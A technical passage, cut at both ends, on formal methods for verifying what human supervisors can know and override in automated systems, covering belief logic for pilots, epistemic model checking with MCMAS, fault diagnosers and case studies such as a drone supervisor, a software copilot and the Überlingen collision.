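| x := ∗ | sets x to any real number |
| ?p | continues only if p is true |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times |
| x′ = v & q | lets x change at rate v for any length of time while q stays true |

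The formula [α] p means that p is true after every possible run of α.

d4L separates the true altitude, alt, from the altitude the pilot has in mind, alt_h. There is one real world with one value of alt, and a set of worlds that the pilot considers possible, each with its own value of alt_h. B_h p means that p is true in all of these worlds, and P_h p that it is true in at least one. If every value of alt_h is above 1,000 feet and the aircraft is at 800, the pilot has a false belief.

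Observation changes this set of worlds through the *learning operator*. L_h(γ) runs the program γ in each world that the pilot considers possible and keeps all the outcomes. After L_h(?*high* ∪ ?*low*), she knows that she is high or low but not which, whereas after L_h(?*high*) ∪ L_h(?*low*), she knows which. Platzer and Martins stress this difference in their poster *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*. They also stress that the proof rules have to discard old statements about what is possible, because one look at the altimeter can rule out that the pilot is low, even though she may have thought it possible before.

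### When the altitude controller may descend

The pilot in the example repeatedly observes, decides and flies. Altitude is in thousands of feet, and the vertical speed v is either 1 or −1, so the plane climbs or descends a thousand feet per second. This speed is unrealistic for an airliner but keeps the arithmetic simple. The altimeter overstates the altitude by less than ε, and less than T seconds pass before the next decision.

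| Part | Program |
|---|---|
| observe | L_h(alt_h := ∗; ?(alt_h − alt < ε)) |
| decide | (?B_h(alt_h − T − ε > 0); v := −1) ∪ (?P_h(alt_h − T − ε ≤ 0); v := 1) |
| move | t := 0; t′ = 1, alt′ = v & t < T |

She descends only if she *believes* that the perceived altitude exceeds T + ε. If she considers it even *possible* that it does not, she climbs. Martins and colleagues prove by hand that

(alt > 0 ∧ T > 0) → [(observe; decide; move)∗] alt > 0

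If she chooses to descend, she believes that alt_h > T + ε. From the observation, she also believes that alt > alt_h − ε. Together these give B_h(alt > T). This formula doesn't mention alt_h, and alt has the same value in all her worlds, so alt > T is true in reality. She loses less than T of altitude before her next decision, so she stays above the ground. She also stays above it if she climbs. In both cases, alt > 0 is true when the next round begins, so the same argument applies to every later round.

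With one second between decisions and an altimeter error of less than 100 feet, the threshold is 1,100 feet. If the altimeter shows 1,150 feet, the aircraft is above 1,050 feet and will still be above 50 feet after a second of descent. Without the allowance for error, the threshold would be 1,000 feet, and a pilot who read 1,050 feet could be at 960 feet and hit the ground.

The proof is correct, but safety is easy to prove in this model because the pilot never descends and the aircraft only climbs. The observation limits only how far the perceived altitude may lie *above* the true one. After "alt_h := ∗", the pilot considers every lower value possible, including values below the ground, so she can never believe that all of them exceed 1,100 feet. The poster's version leaves out "alt_h := ∗", which allows a descent, but the pilot then never takes a fresh reading.

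An earlier example in the same paper provides the remedy, an altimeter that may be wrong by up to ε in either direction. With that observation and the same figures, the pilot sometimes descends.

| True altitude (feet) | Altitudes she considers possible | All above 1,100? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 950 to 1,150 | no | climb |
| 1,150 | 1,050 to 1,250 | no | climb |
| 1,250 | 1,150 to 1,350 | yes | descend, staying above 250 |

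The safety proof still works, since it needs only the upper limit. But the pilot is now more careful than necessary, because she descends only above 1,200 feet. The sensor error counts twice, once in the range of altitudes she considers possible and again in the threshold. A threshold of 1,000 feet would be enough here, because the true altitude is always in that range. A pilot who treated a single reading as the true altitude would need the full 1,100 feet.

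Martins and colleagues admit that an engineer could write this example without belief operators, by treating alt_h as an ordinary variable holding one reading. That version does descend, even with the one-sided limit. They argue that translating controllers this way becomes error-prone as the controllers get more complex. If the pilot may also descend slowly when she thinks it only possible that she is high enough, the engineer has to add ε in that test instead of subtracting it. The translation also fails for statements that a good outcome is possible, because these require only one favourable reading, while a belief has to hold in every world she considers possible.

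Beliefs in d4L are only about the physical world, so the logic cannot express that a machine believes its supervisor has noticed a warning. A handover would require such a belief, as would a machine that waits for a veto.

The safety proof also depends on the limit ε on sensor error. On Air France 447, the left airspeed reading fell by more than 200 knots within moments, and an ε large enough to cover that would make the reading useless. An engineer could add a failed sensor to the observation, but the pilot would then consider every altitude possible and always climb. Climbing is always safe in this model, but the Air France aircraft lost about 50 knots as it climbed, and then stalled.

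## Checking knowledge requirements by model checking

Martins and colleagues proved their controller safe by hand, and Ahrenbach had to construct each proof before Coq could check it. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can check a formula without a person constructing a proof. It finds every state the system can reach and determines which ones satisfy the formula. Computer scientists call this *model checking* and mostly use it for formulas about time. A requirement such as G(dis(a) → K_h dis(a)) also needs a rule for evaluating K_h.

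The open-source model checker MCMAS has such a rule. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi's *MCMAS* (2015) describes the method, which is simple enough to carry out by hand on a small model.

### Describing the system

The engineer describes each agent by its variables, actions, *protocol* and *evolution rule*. The values of the variables make up the agent's local state. The protocol lists the actions available in each local state, and the evolution rule gives the next local state, which may depend on every agent's last action. One of the agents is the environment, and the engineer can make some of its variables visible to particular agents. The engineer also lists the initial states and defines each proposition in terms of the variables.

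An agent's knowledge depends only on its own variables and the environment variables it can see. If the machine acts but everything the supervisor sees and stores stays the same, she learns nothing from the action.

Suppose the delivery drone tests its people detector and then approaches the drop area. Release is disallowed if the area is occupied or the detector has failed, which is the stricter of the two rules considered earlier. During the test, the display shows "pass" or "fail". During the approach, it is red if the detector reports people and green otherwise. The supervisor sees only the display. She does not intervene in this model, because it is used to check what she can know.

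Two phases, two conditions of the area, two conditions of the detector and four displays give 32 combinations, most of which never occur. To find those that do, the tool starts with the initial states (here s1 to s4), adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until it finds no new states.

| State | Phase | Drop area | Detector | Display | dis(release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | test | clear | working | "pass" | false |
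| s2 | test | occupied | working | "pass" | true |
| s3 | test | clear | failed | "fail" | true |
| s4 | test | occupied | failed | "fail" | true |
| s5 | approach | clear | working | green | false |
| s6 | approach | occupied | working | red | true |
| s7 | approach | clear | failed | green | true |
| s8 | approach | occupied | failed | green | true |

The area and the detector do not change, so s1 leads to s5, s2 to s6, s3 to s7 and s4 to s8. Each approach state leads back to itself, because MCMAS requires every state to have a successor.

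### Running the rule for K_h by hand

Let *pending* be true during the approach, and write dis for dis(release). The requirement is

G((pending ∧ dis) → K_h dis)

The tool works from the inside of the formula outwards, and for each part it computes the set of reachable states where that part is true. For K_h dis, it takes three steps:

1. Find the reachable states where dis is false. These are s1 and s5.
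2. Add every reachable state that the supervisor cannot distinguish from one of them. The display shows "pass" in s2 as well as s1, and it is green in s7 and s8 as well as s5. The set is now s1, s2, s5, s7 and s8.
3. Remove this set from the reachable states. K_h dis is true in the states that remain: s3, s4 and s6.

Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, points out that checking whether an agent knows p uses the same calculation that tools already use for "p is true in every next state", except that it follows links between states the agent cannot distinguish instead of steps in time.

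A release is pending and disallowed in s6, s7 and s8, but the supervisor knows this only in s6. The part of the requirement inside G therefore fails in s7 and s8, and the G formula fails in every state that can lead to them. These states include the initial states s3 and s4, so the design does not meet the requirement.

A model checker also produces a *counterexample*. For a formula about time, this is usually a path to a bad state, but for a formula about knowledge the engineer also needs a second state that the supervisor cannot distinguish from the last one on the path. Here the path is s3, s7 and the second state is s5. The detector failed its test and the display then turned green, so the supervisor cannot rule out that she is watching a flight with a working detector. In s3 she knew that release was disallowed. She lost that knowledge one step later, although neither the area nor the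 detector had changed.

The design can be repaired by keeping the word "fail" on the screen or by changing the machine's protocol so that it flies home after a failed test. With the second repair, s7 and s8 are no longer reachable, so s5 is the only reachable state with a green display. When the supervisor sees green, she now knows that release is allowed, even though the display itself has not changed. A tool that also counted unreachable states would wrongly reject this design.

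### Group knowledge as a search

The rule for mutual knowledge differs only in the second step, where the tool adds every state that *some* member of the group cannot distinguish from a failing one. For distributed knowledge, the tool adds only the states that *no* member can distinguish from a failing one.

For common knowledge, the tool repeats the second step of the rule for mutual knowledge until the set stops growing. In the earlier example of alerts that may get lost, the worlds are w0 to w4, and release is allowed only in w0, so the set starts with only w0. The human cannot distinguish w1 from w0, so the first round adds w1. The machine cannot distinguish w2 from w1, so the second round adds w2. After four rounds the set contains all five worlds, so it is not common knowledge in any world that release is disallowed. In a finite model, a computer can therefore decide common knowledge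 by ordinary graph search.

Lomuscio and colleagues give a similar example in which a sender repeats one bit over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives. The model includes a *fairness condition*, an assumption that the channel works in both directions infinitely often. Without it, the environment could drop every message, and any requirement that a message eventually arrives would fail. An engineer who adds such a condition to a supervisory model assumes that the link never fails permanently.

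### Sets too large to list

A system with n yes/no variables can have 2ⁿ states, so MCMAS represents a set of states as a *binary decision diagram* instead of listing them one by one. The diagram is a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and merges identical parts. In a small example from Lomuscio and colleagues, this reduces a 15-node tree to 5 nodes.

The diagrams also make the rule for K_h efficient, because the tool never has to compare pairs of states. In the drone example, it starts with the set {s1, s5} and erases every variable that the supervisor cannot see, which leaves the condition "the display shows 'pass' or is green". It then finds the reachable states that meet this condition: s1, s2, s5, s7 and s8.

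### What the supervisor remembers

The rule above gives the supervisor no memory beyond her current local state. Under *perfect recall*, her local state contains everything she has observed so far. In s7 and s8 she has seen "fail" followed by green, and in s5 "pass" followed by green. She can therefore tell s7 and s8 from s5, so the original design meets the requirement.

In MCMAS, the engineer can get this result by giving the supervisor an extra variable that records whether she saw "fail". It would take an experiment to find out whether a real supervisor would still remember this after an hour's flight. If the engineer isn't sure, it is safer to leave the variable out, because extra memory can only add to what the supervisor knows about the area and the detector.

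Memory also affects how hard the check is. If a tool has a list of all the states, it can sort them by the supervisor's display and evaluate K_h p in a single pass. The check is harder when the system is described compactly, for example as a set of interacting programs. The problem is then PSPACE-complete even for ordinary formulas about time, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Lomuscio and colleagues note that adding knowledge to the formulas does not make it harder, as long as knowledge depends only on the current local state.

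With perfect recall, the tool may need to track the set of states the system could be in after each sequence of observations, and n states can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. If the formula is about what the machine knows about the human's knowledge, and both remember everything, the tool may need to track sets of these sets. The model checker MCK offers perfect recall and an intermediate option in which agents know the time, but in 2015 it supported perfect recall for only one agent.

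Requirements about strategic ability are harder still. By default, MCMAS lets an agent choose different actions in states that look the same to it. On the console with two stop buttons, MCMAS would report that the supervisor can stop the release, because in each world one of the buttons works. With the option that restricts agents to uniform strategies, it would report that the supervisor cannot. An engineer who checks a capability requirement should use this option.

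The restriction makes the search difficult because the tool can no longer handle each state separately. With 20 possible displays and three actions, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, uniform strategies without memory. A simple game shows why an efficient general method is unlikely. The console displays one clause of a logical formula, such as "x or not-y or z", and the supervisor picks a term. The console then shows only the name of that term's variable, and she must say whether the variable is true. She wins if her answer makes the term true. Without memory, she has to give the same answer for x in every clause, so a strategy that always wins amounts to a solution of the whole formula. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so a method that always ran in polynomial time would prove that P = NP.

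Model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have partial information and perfect recall. Checking an override requirement with a deadline of d steps is still decidable, because a supervisor in a finite model has only finitely many plans for those d steps.

### Alarms based on what an observer can know

A supervisor with a poor memory can still do well if an alarm system keeps track of past observations. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components using Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) specifies such alarms for spacecraft. The observer is a program called a *diagnoser*, which reads the sensors, keeps a record of everything it has observed, and raises alarms about faults that no sensor shows directly.

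Let β be the condition to detect, A the alarm and d the longest acceptable delay. O≤d β means that β was true at some point in the last d steps, and K is the diagnoser's knowledge. Leaving out a detail about when observations arrive, the specification has these parts:

| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| correct | G(A → O≤d β) | there are no false alarms |
| complete | G(β → F≤d A) | the alarm comes within d steps |
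| diagnosable | G(β → F≤d K O≤d β) | within d steps, the observations are enough to establish that β occurred |
| maximal | G(K O≤d β → A) | the alarm is on whenever the diagnoser knows that β occurred |

The formulas for correctness and completeness do not contain K, so an ordinary temporal model checker can handle them, as Bozzano notes in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017). Bozzano and colleagues prove that a correct diagnoser nevertheless knows O≤d β whenever it raises the alarm, much as in the knowledge of preconditions theorem. They also prove that no diagnoser can be both correct and complete unless β is diagnosable. An engineer can therefore check whether the sensors are good enough before anyone designs the diagnoser.

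That check does not need a special tool either. The engineer can run two copies of the system side by side, force them to produce the same observations, and search for a pair of runs in which β occurs in only one. For the drone with perfect recall, β is "a disallowed release is pending", and the search finds no such pair because runs with a working detector start with "pass" and runs with a failed one start with "fail". A system with n states has at most n² pairs of states, far fewer than the 2ⁿ sets of states.

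Many real faults cannot be diagnosed on every run. For example, a burnt-out light bulb cannot be detected until someone tries to switch it on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore let the designer require an alarm only on runs where the fault can be inferred with certainty from the observations. In their example of a device with two batteries, a diagnoser can be certain that battery 1 leaks if the battery was charged, the device switched to battery 2, and battery 1 still lost charge. The diagnoser needs memory to detect this leak because it must recall that battery 1 was charged earlier.

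They also generate diagnosers automatically. After each observation, a diagnoser works out the set of states the system could be in and raises the alarm if the condition is true in all of them. Thales Alenia Space, a satellite manufacturer, tried the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter with 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables. Most of the faults were not diagnosable on every run. The resulting diagnoser had only 754 states, because the spacecraft's observations led to very few of the enormous number of possible sets. A diagnoser from a second project with more detailed timing had 2,413 states.

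For human override, an engineer can replace β with dis(a) and set d to 0. A correct and maximal alarm is then on exactly when the sensor readings so far establish that the action is disallowed, and a supervisor who sees the alarm also knows that the action is disallowed. With a longer delay, she would learn only that it was disallowed at some point in the last d steps. That is enough for detecting a broken detector but not for detecting people walking through a drop area. The generated diagnosers also distinguish "β is false" from "uncertain". A display should show this difference, because under the cautious rule a supervisor blocks the action when she is uncertain.

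### Commanders and drones in one model

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies MCMAS to a disaster-response scenario that includes people. One team has two drones, two "bronze" commanders, a "silver" commander and a planning program, and the other has one of each. Counting the shared environment, there are 11 agents. Bronze commanders watch the drones' video and can take manual control, while silver commanders assign tasks and routes.

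The model has 31 formulas, and most of the ones printed in the article have the form "whenever this happens, that happens in the next step". If a drone loses contact, the silver commander must stop the drone's teammate, which then waits for a new route. Drones must not take off in heavy rain, strong wind or poor visibility. A drone that detects an intruder or climbs too high must start its emergency manoeuvre. If a drone is about to crash and must choose between a car park and a hangar containing the team's own equipment, it asks the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar.

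Some designs let the system reject a human override. For example, a drone may reject a request for manual control during an emergency manoeuvre or when its battery is low. An engineer should then also check whether the commander can tell when the drone will reject a request.

MCMAS found about 7.0 × 10³⁸ reachable states and finished in 9.521 seconds, which the study presents as evidence that the approach scales. But the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. A model with 129 unrelated Boolean variables has about 6.8 × 10³⁸ states, and a decision diagram can represent the full set with a single node. In tests by Lomuscio and colleagues, a card game with 129 Boolean variables in its encoding took almost five hours, while a privacy protocol with 1,803 took 14 minutes. The short running time shows that this model has a regular structure, which a more realistic model of the commanders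 might not have.

In the counterexample that the study explains in detail, the silver commander refuses permission to hit the hangar, which violates a formula about the authorisation. Another formula explicitly allows the commander to refuse, so the trace shows a human veto working as intended. The engineer should therefore correct the violated formula rather than the drone.

Two of the formulas use knowledge. According to the English explanation of the simpler one, a bronze commander knows that she cannot request manual control while her drone is in an emergency manoeuvre. The printed formula is different. In the notation used here, with b for the bronze commander, it is

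G(request → K_b allowed)

This does not mention the emergency. Judging by their names, both propositions also describe the commander's own state in the model. An agent always knows its own local state, so K_b allowed is true exactly when *allowed* is, and the knowledge operator makes no difference. The second formula replaces K_b with common knowledge in the whole group, and its printed form does not match its explanation either. A formula that tests the commander's display has to be about the drone:

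G(avoiding → K_b avoiding)

where *avoiding* means that the drone is in an emergency manoeuvre. If this fails, she may ask for control just when the drone will refuse, and not know why.

MCMAS assumes that every agent can instantly observe the others' actions, and the study questions how realistic this is. It is probably unrealistic for a commander with several video feeds. The engineer can deal with this by storing in the commander's local state only what the commander would really notice.

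### Why few engineers model what operators know

Wang and Pinto suggest three reasons why such models are rare. Experts in fields like aviation lack intuitive tools for building them, perhaps because it is unclear what the parts of the model correspond to in a human operator. Few efficient checkers handle formulas that mix time and knowledge. The logic has the problem of logical omniscience. Wang and Pinto also found that formal models of operators in general offer little support for uncertainty, and that few tools connect a modelling program to a checker.

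Raimondi similarly suggests that temporal logic is popular because a path in the model corresponds to a possible execution of the program, so engineers can see what a formula is about. A program's local state also corresponds to something concrete, the content of its memory, but nobody can read out an operator's local state in the same way.

These problems are less serious for override than they may seem. Moses and Shamo's test for designs requires only a model of what the operator could see and remember, not of how she thinks. Checking their notion of bounded knowledge does not require a new algorithm either, because what the operator concludes depends only on her local state. The engineer can define K̂_h dis(a) as an ordinary proposition that is true in listed local states, and MCMAS can then check G(dis(a) → K̂_h dis(a)) like any other temporal formula.

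Uncertainty is harder to add. Raimondi describes an extension that measures belief by counting states. Under this measure, a pilot lacks awareness of a stall if the aircraft is stalling but fewer than 5% of the states she cannot distinguish from the actual one are stalls. Wang and Pinto report that researchers applied a logic with degrees of belief to Air France 447 and concluded that, just before the crash, the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays. But counting treats every state as equally likely, so a useful degree of belief also needs the probabilities of the faults. In the drone example, release is disallowed in two of the three states with a green display, so the supervisor would count as 67% sure that it is disallowed, even if the detector fails only once in a thousand flights.

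Imperial College London distributes MCMAS with support for time, knowledge and strategic ability. Its *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions for systems with an unlimited number of agents, for security properties, and for open systems, which agents can join or leave. These versions would help with a large fleet of drones but, like most development of these tools, they do not make it easier to model the person at the console.

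Recent work has not closed this gap. The 2025 papers by Farestam and Gurov and by Liu and Wang are theoretical, and the 2026 work by Mavridou and colleagues and by Banik and Hovakimyan contains no formulas about knowledge. To check a real console, an engineer still has to model the operator by hand.

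## Verifying human-machine teams without knowledge operators

Engineers who verify a system that includes a person usually model the person's actions but not her knowledge. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey of methods that build robot controllers automatically from formulas, describes work that treats people as sources of uncertainty, adversaries, collaborators or agents with uncertain behaviour. Ordinary model checkers can handle such models. The models can also include slips, delays and silence, which the knowledge operator K_h does not represent.

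This kind of check covers only the procedure the engineer wrote for the person. If the drone's supervisor follows the procedure "block on red", a model checker will find the run in which a failed detector misleads her. It will not show that every other procedure based on the same display also fails. A failed check of dis(a) → K_h dis(a) would show that.

### A pilot and a software copilot

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) pairs a human pilot with a software copilot and gives the pilot the final say. The work is part of a NASA-sponsored project on urban air mobility, the planned use of small aircraft for short trips in cities, and it models the pilot in unusual detail.

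In the unreliable-sensor scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser scanner (lidar) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's own motion. These two agree with each other but not with the GPS, so the copilot tells the pilot that the GPS is unreliable and shows her its own estimate of the position. She can agree or disagree.

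In the aborted-landing scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot reminds her about the GPS, calculates routes to other landing sites and recommends one, with reasons. She either accepts it or asks for alternatives and chooses one herself.

The division of work follows crew resource management, the training in cooperation that airline crews receive. One of its rules is that a speaker waits for an acknowledgement, to be sure the other crew member knows what was said. In the notation used here, the purpose of the rule is K_m K_h p. The model contains only the acknowledgement, so a pilot who presses "agree" without reading the message counts as informed.

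Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe each component, including the pilot, by an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what the component may rely on and what it must deliver. A tool called AGREE then checks whether the contracts together imply the requirements for the whole team, without analyzing the components' internals. They write the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose requirements on a person, but simulations can test whether pilots behave as expected, and the interface can enforce some of that behavior. For example, the display could grey out the abort button except during landing.

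Two contract terms matter most in the sensor scenario:

- The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor exactly when the copilot reported it unreliable one step earlier.
- The copilot keeps using the same sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and the copilot has recommended another.

AGREE proved nine properties of the team. One gives the pilot a veto, so if she disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the copilot does not change it. Another applies to the more dangerous case, when the aircraft is using a sensor that the copilot considers unreliable. At least one of three things must be true in that case: the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor became unreliable only at this step, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

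Suppose that the sensor was already unreliable one step ago and that a reliable one was available. The copilot reported the problem and recommended the other sensor, so the pilot has answered, as her contract requires. If she had agreed, the copilot would have switched sensors, so she must have disagreed. The argument relies on her answering, whether or not she is right.

### Checking the copilot's program

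The contracts do not establish whether the real copilot satisfies them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the copilot in Soar, a language for rule-based agents, and built a translator from Soar to the model checker nuXmv. The translator turns each rule's condition into a condition on a step of the model. They then ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing.

The whole process exposed nine errors. The copilot's rules did not handle the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" because another module did. The copilot also failed to check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it, although its contract required this. An error in the pilot's "requirements" made her choose a landing site one step too late. The translator also introduced errors, including a variable with the wrong type that let nuXmv prove properties that should have failed.

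The Soar copilot has no equivalent of the contract's "recommended sensor", so the nuXmv formulas capture the contract's intent but not its exact meaning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest developing the program from the contracts in future, instead of in parallel with them.

### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 study left open what happens if the pilot answers late or not at all. Davis's talk about the project, *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the team later used a tool called AMASE, which lets components break their contracts, to analyse faults such as a delayed response. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the result for a pilot who does not respond.

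Two team requirements fail. One states only that the pilot responds. The other concerns the use of an unreliable sensor, and its counterexample has two steps. In the first step, the copilot judges sensor 1 unreliable and recommends sensor 2. In the second, the pilot has not responded, so the copilot keeps using sensor 1. If the pilot answered one step late, the property would still be violated until the answer arrived.

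In the new design, the copilot switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds. It does this only if the error is within a "safety threshold", a term the paper uses elsewhere for the most serious of four ranges. If the term means the same here, the change does not cover the counterexample, where the errors are in the two intermediate ranges.

The copilot also learns when to raise an alert. In the intermediate ranges, it gives fewer alerts of a kind that the pilot has rejected. This changes what she can infer when there is no alert. Before the copilot learns, the lack of an alert means that it has found no significant disagreement between the sensors, but afterwards there may be an error of a size that she once dismissed. The display shows which ranges now trigger an alert, but this helps only if she checks it. Davis reports that the team proved every requirement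 again after adding an earlier learning function, but a requirement about sensors and answers does not cover what the pilot can infer when there is no alert.

In *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, NASA researchers Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025) list the performance of whole teams and clear, timely communication within them among the subjects that still need research.

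### The sensor property with K_h

Even a pilot who always answers can be wrong. Let use₁ mean that sensor 1 is in use, flag₁ that the copilot considers it unreliable, and ok₁ that its position is accurate. Let *new* and *none* stand for the two exceptions, that the problem is new and that no reliable sensor was available. The proved property is

(use₁ ∧ flag₁) → (disagree_h ∨ new ∨ none)

A stricter version allows the aircraft to keep using the sensor only if the pilot *knows* that it is accurate:

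(use₁ ∧ flag₁) → (K_h ok₁ ∨ new ∨ none)

The second formula follows from the first if disagree_h → K_h ok₁, and this is what the original takes for granted. By the knowledge of preconditions theorem, the pilot has to meet this condition if she is to disagree only when the sensor is accurate. If she is to agree only when it is inaccurate, agree_h → K_h ¬ok₁ must hold too. Her contract also makes her answer every alert. Ignoring the one-step delay, these conditions together give

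flag₁ → (K_h ok₁ ∨ K_h ¬ok₁)

Whenever the copilot raises an alert, the pilot must know whether it is right.

Whether she can know this depends on what the alert is based on. The copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close to that of at least one other sensor. Three of the nine proved properties state that a single sensor can never be the only reliable one. They hold wherever the aircraft is, because closeness is mutual. "Reliable" in this model therefore means that a sensor agrees with another sensor, even if both are wrong.

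| World | GPS | Lidar and IMU | What the screen shows | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | wrong | right | GPS differs from the other two | agree |
| w2 | right | both wrong in the same way | GPS differs from the other two | disagree |

If the pilot's only source of information is the screen, she cannot tell these worlds apart, and any answer she gives is wrong in one of them. An engineer might leave w2 out of R because it seems too unlikely. The pilot would then know that the copilot is right, but she would never have a good reason to disagree, so her veto would be pointless.

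The veto is useful only if the pilot has information that the copilot lacks, such as a landmark she can see through the window. The engineer should then include this view in the pilot's local state and check whether it is enough to settle the question. It will not always be enough (at night, for example), so it would also help to let the pilot answer "not sure" and to specify what the copilot does in that case.

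### Conflicting advice over Überlingen

Some simulation languages, such as Brahms, let modelers give simulated people beliefs but have no logic that determines what those people are in a position to know. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues (2013) used Brahms to study the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002.

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It gives a *traffic advisory* about 48 seconds before a predicted collision, telling the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and a *resolution advisory* at about 35 seconds, telling them how to avoid it. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before TCAS told them to climb. They followed the controller, although the rules gave TCAS priority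 in such a conflict. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advice, which was also to descend.

The controller had noticed the danger late. A colleague was resting, and maintenance had degraded the radar and cut off the phones. The controller was also busy with a third aircraft, which was landing late at Friedrichshafen.

The Brahms model includes the crews, two controllers, the aircraft, TCAS, radar and phones. It stores facts separately from each agent's beliefs about them. It also gives many activities a range of possible durations, so the order of events varies between runs. In ten simulations of the night of the accident, the outcome depended on when the controller intervened.

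| Controller intervened | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| before the traffic advisory | 3 | 0 |
| between the two advisories | 5 | 2 |
| about 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | 2 | 0 |

When the controller acted early, the Tupolev was already descending, so TCAS gave the Boeing an advisory to climb. In the two collisions, the Tupolev's crew disengaged the autopilot to descend just as TCAS issued its resolution advisory. When they began descending four or five seconds after the advisory, the aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 feet. An order to descend that was helpful at one moment could therefore be fatal shortly afterwards. The two late interventions look safe only because the modelled Tupolev crew ignores TCAS and flies level while the Boeing descends.

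Rungta and colleagues also used a form of model checking that runs the simulator with different combinations of activity durations. A single run took about 15 minutes, so they tried only the shortest, median and longest duration of each activity. About a third of the runs ended in a collision, but this fraction doesn't estimate the probability of the accident because it gives each combination equal weight. The search found collisions in which the controller finished with the third aircraft before the first TCAS advisory, as in the real accident. None of the ten simulations had reproduced this.

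Brahms can also assign a probability to a change of belief, such as a 70% chance that a pilot concludes the aircraft is not stalling. The Überlingen model sets all these probabilities to 100%, so the results do not measure how likely anyone was to hold a false belief.

An analyst can start the crew with the belief that TCAS outranks the controller and see whether the aircraft still collide. But the analyst writes the rules that produce these beliefs, and Brahms does not calculate whether a person's information justifies them. K_h would separate two problems here. The first is that the controller lacked information, because only the pilots could report TCAS's advice, and so had no way to know that the order to descend had become disallowed. The second concerns the Tupolev's crew, who had heard both instructions. TCAS gives two equipped aircraft opposite advice, so a crew that knew this could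 have inferred from "climb" that TCAS was telling the Boeing to descend. If the crew did not know this, or did not know which instruction took priority, the remedy was training.

Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) likewise combined the two methods in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*. They studied Tarom flight 381, on which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised its pilots, and found that model checking alone has difficulty with systems of this kind. This is probably because such surprises depend on continuously changing quantities, like speed, and a model checker can handle the physics of flight only in simplified form.

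The urban air mobility study had a similar problem. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues left out their description of how the aircraft responds to its controls, nuXmv produced a counterexample in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. A simulator can include realistic physics, but it simulates only one run at a time and may miss the dangerous one. It makes sense to use the model checker to look for suspicious sequences of events and the simulator to check whether they could really happen.

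### Human errors generated from a procedure

The copilot's fault analysis relied on an engineer to think of the case of a silent pilot. In *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019) generate human errors automatically from a *task model*, which describes how a person should do the job.

The task model breaks the job into activities and the activities into actions. Each is ready, in progress or done, and conditions determine when it may start, repeat or end. The method adds steps that violate these conditions:

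| Error | What happens |
|---|---|
| omission | the person skips something or stops too soon |
| intrusion | she does something when she should not |
| restart | she begins an activity again without a reason |
| delay | she does not move on when she should |
| substitution | she enters a wrong value or uses the wrong control |
| misremembering | she stores a wrong value in memory, or stores the value under the wrong item |

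Without a limit on errors, the modelled person could do anything at any time and almost every system would fail the check, so the engineer sets a maximum number. A successful check proves that the modelled system is safe for up to that many errors of the chosen types.

Allowing at most one error, the method found that a radiation therapy machine had a fault much like the Therac-25's editing fault. When the machine checked the power level before treatment, no single error could trigger the fault. The check does not help the operator recognise the danger, but the patient's safety no longer depends on her doing so.

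Bolton and colleagues then modelled a procedure for Apache helicopter pilots, who must locate targets, get clearance over the radio and fire only on hostile ones. A pilot who followed the procedure never fired on friendly forces. In 56 checks, each allowing errors in one activity or action, they found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire. The checks took about 34 hours in total.

In one group of these errors, which matches real incidents, the pilot remembers the wrong location, reads it out over the radio and gets clearance to fire. The person who gives clearance may know that the target at the stated location is hostile, but does not know that the helicopter is somewhere else. A read-back would not catch the mistake, because both have the same wrong location in mind. The helicopter's computer could catch it by sending the true position with the request. The task model reveals the dangerous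 error, and asking what each person knows at that moment shows what information is missing.

The method treats all errors as equally possible, so the number 39 does not measure how dangerous the procedure is. Bolton and colleagues had no helicopter on which to test the other failures. They stress that the results depend on how accurately the analyst describes the task and the machine.

### Controllers that ask a human to take over

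All of these studies examine a design that already exists. In *controller synthesis*, a program constructs the controller from a specification, or reports that none exists. This often happens when the specification has to hold whatever the surroundings do. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, use a human driver to cover the cases that an automatic controller cannot guarantee. They set four conditions:

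- *Monitoring*: the system decides whether to ask for help from what has happened so far, without relying on predictions.
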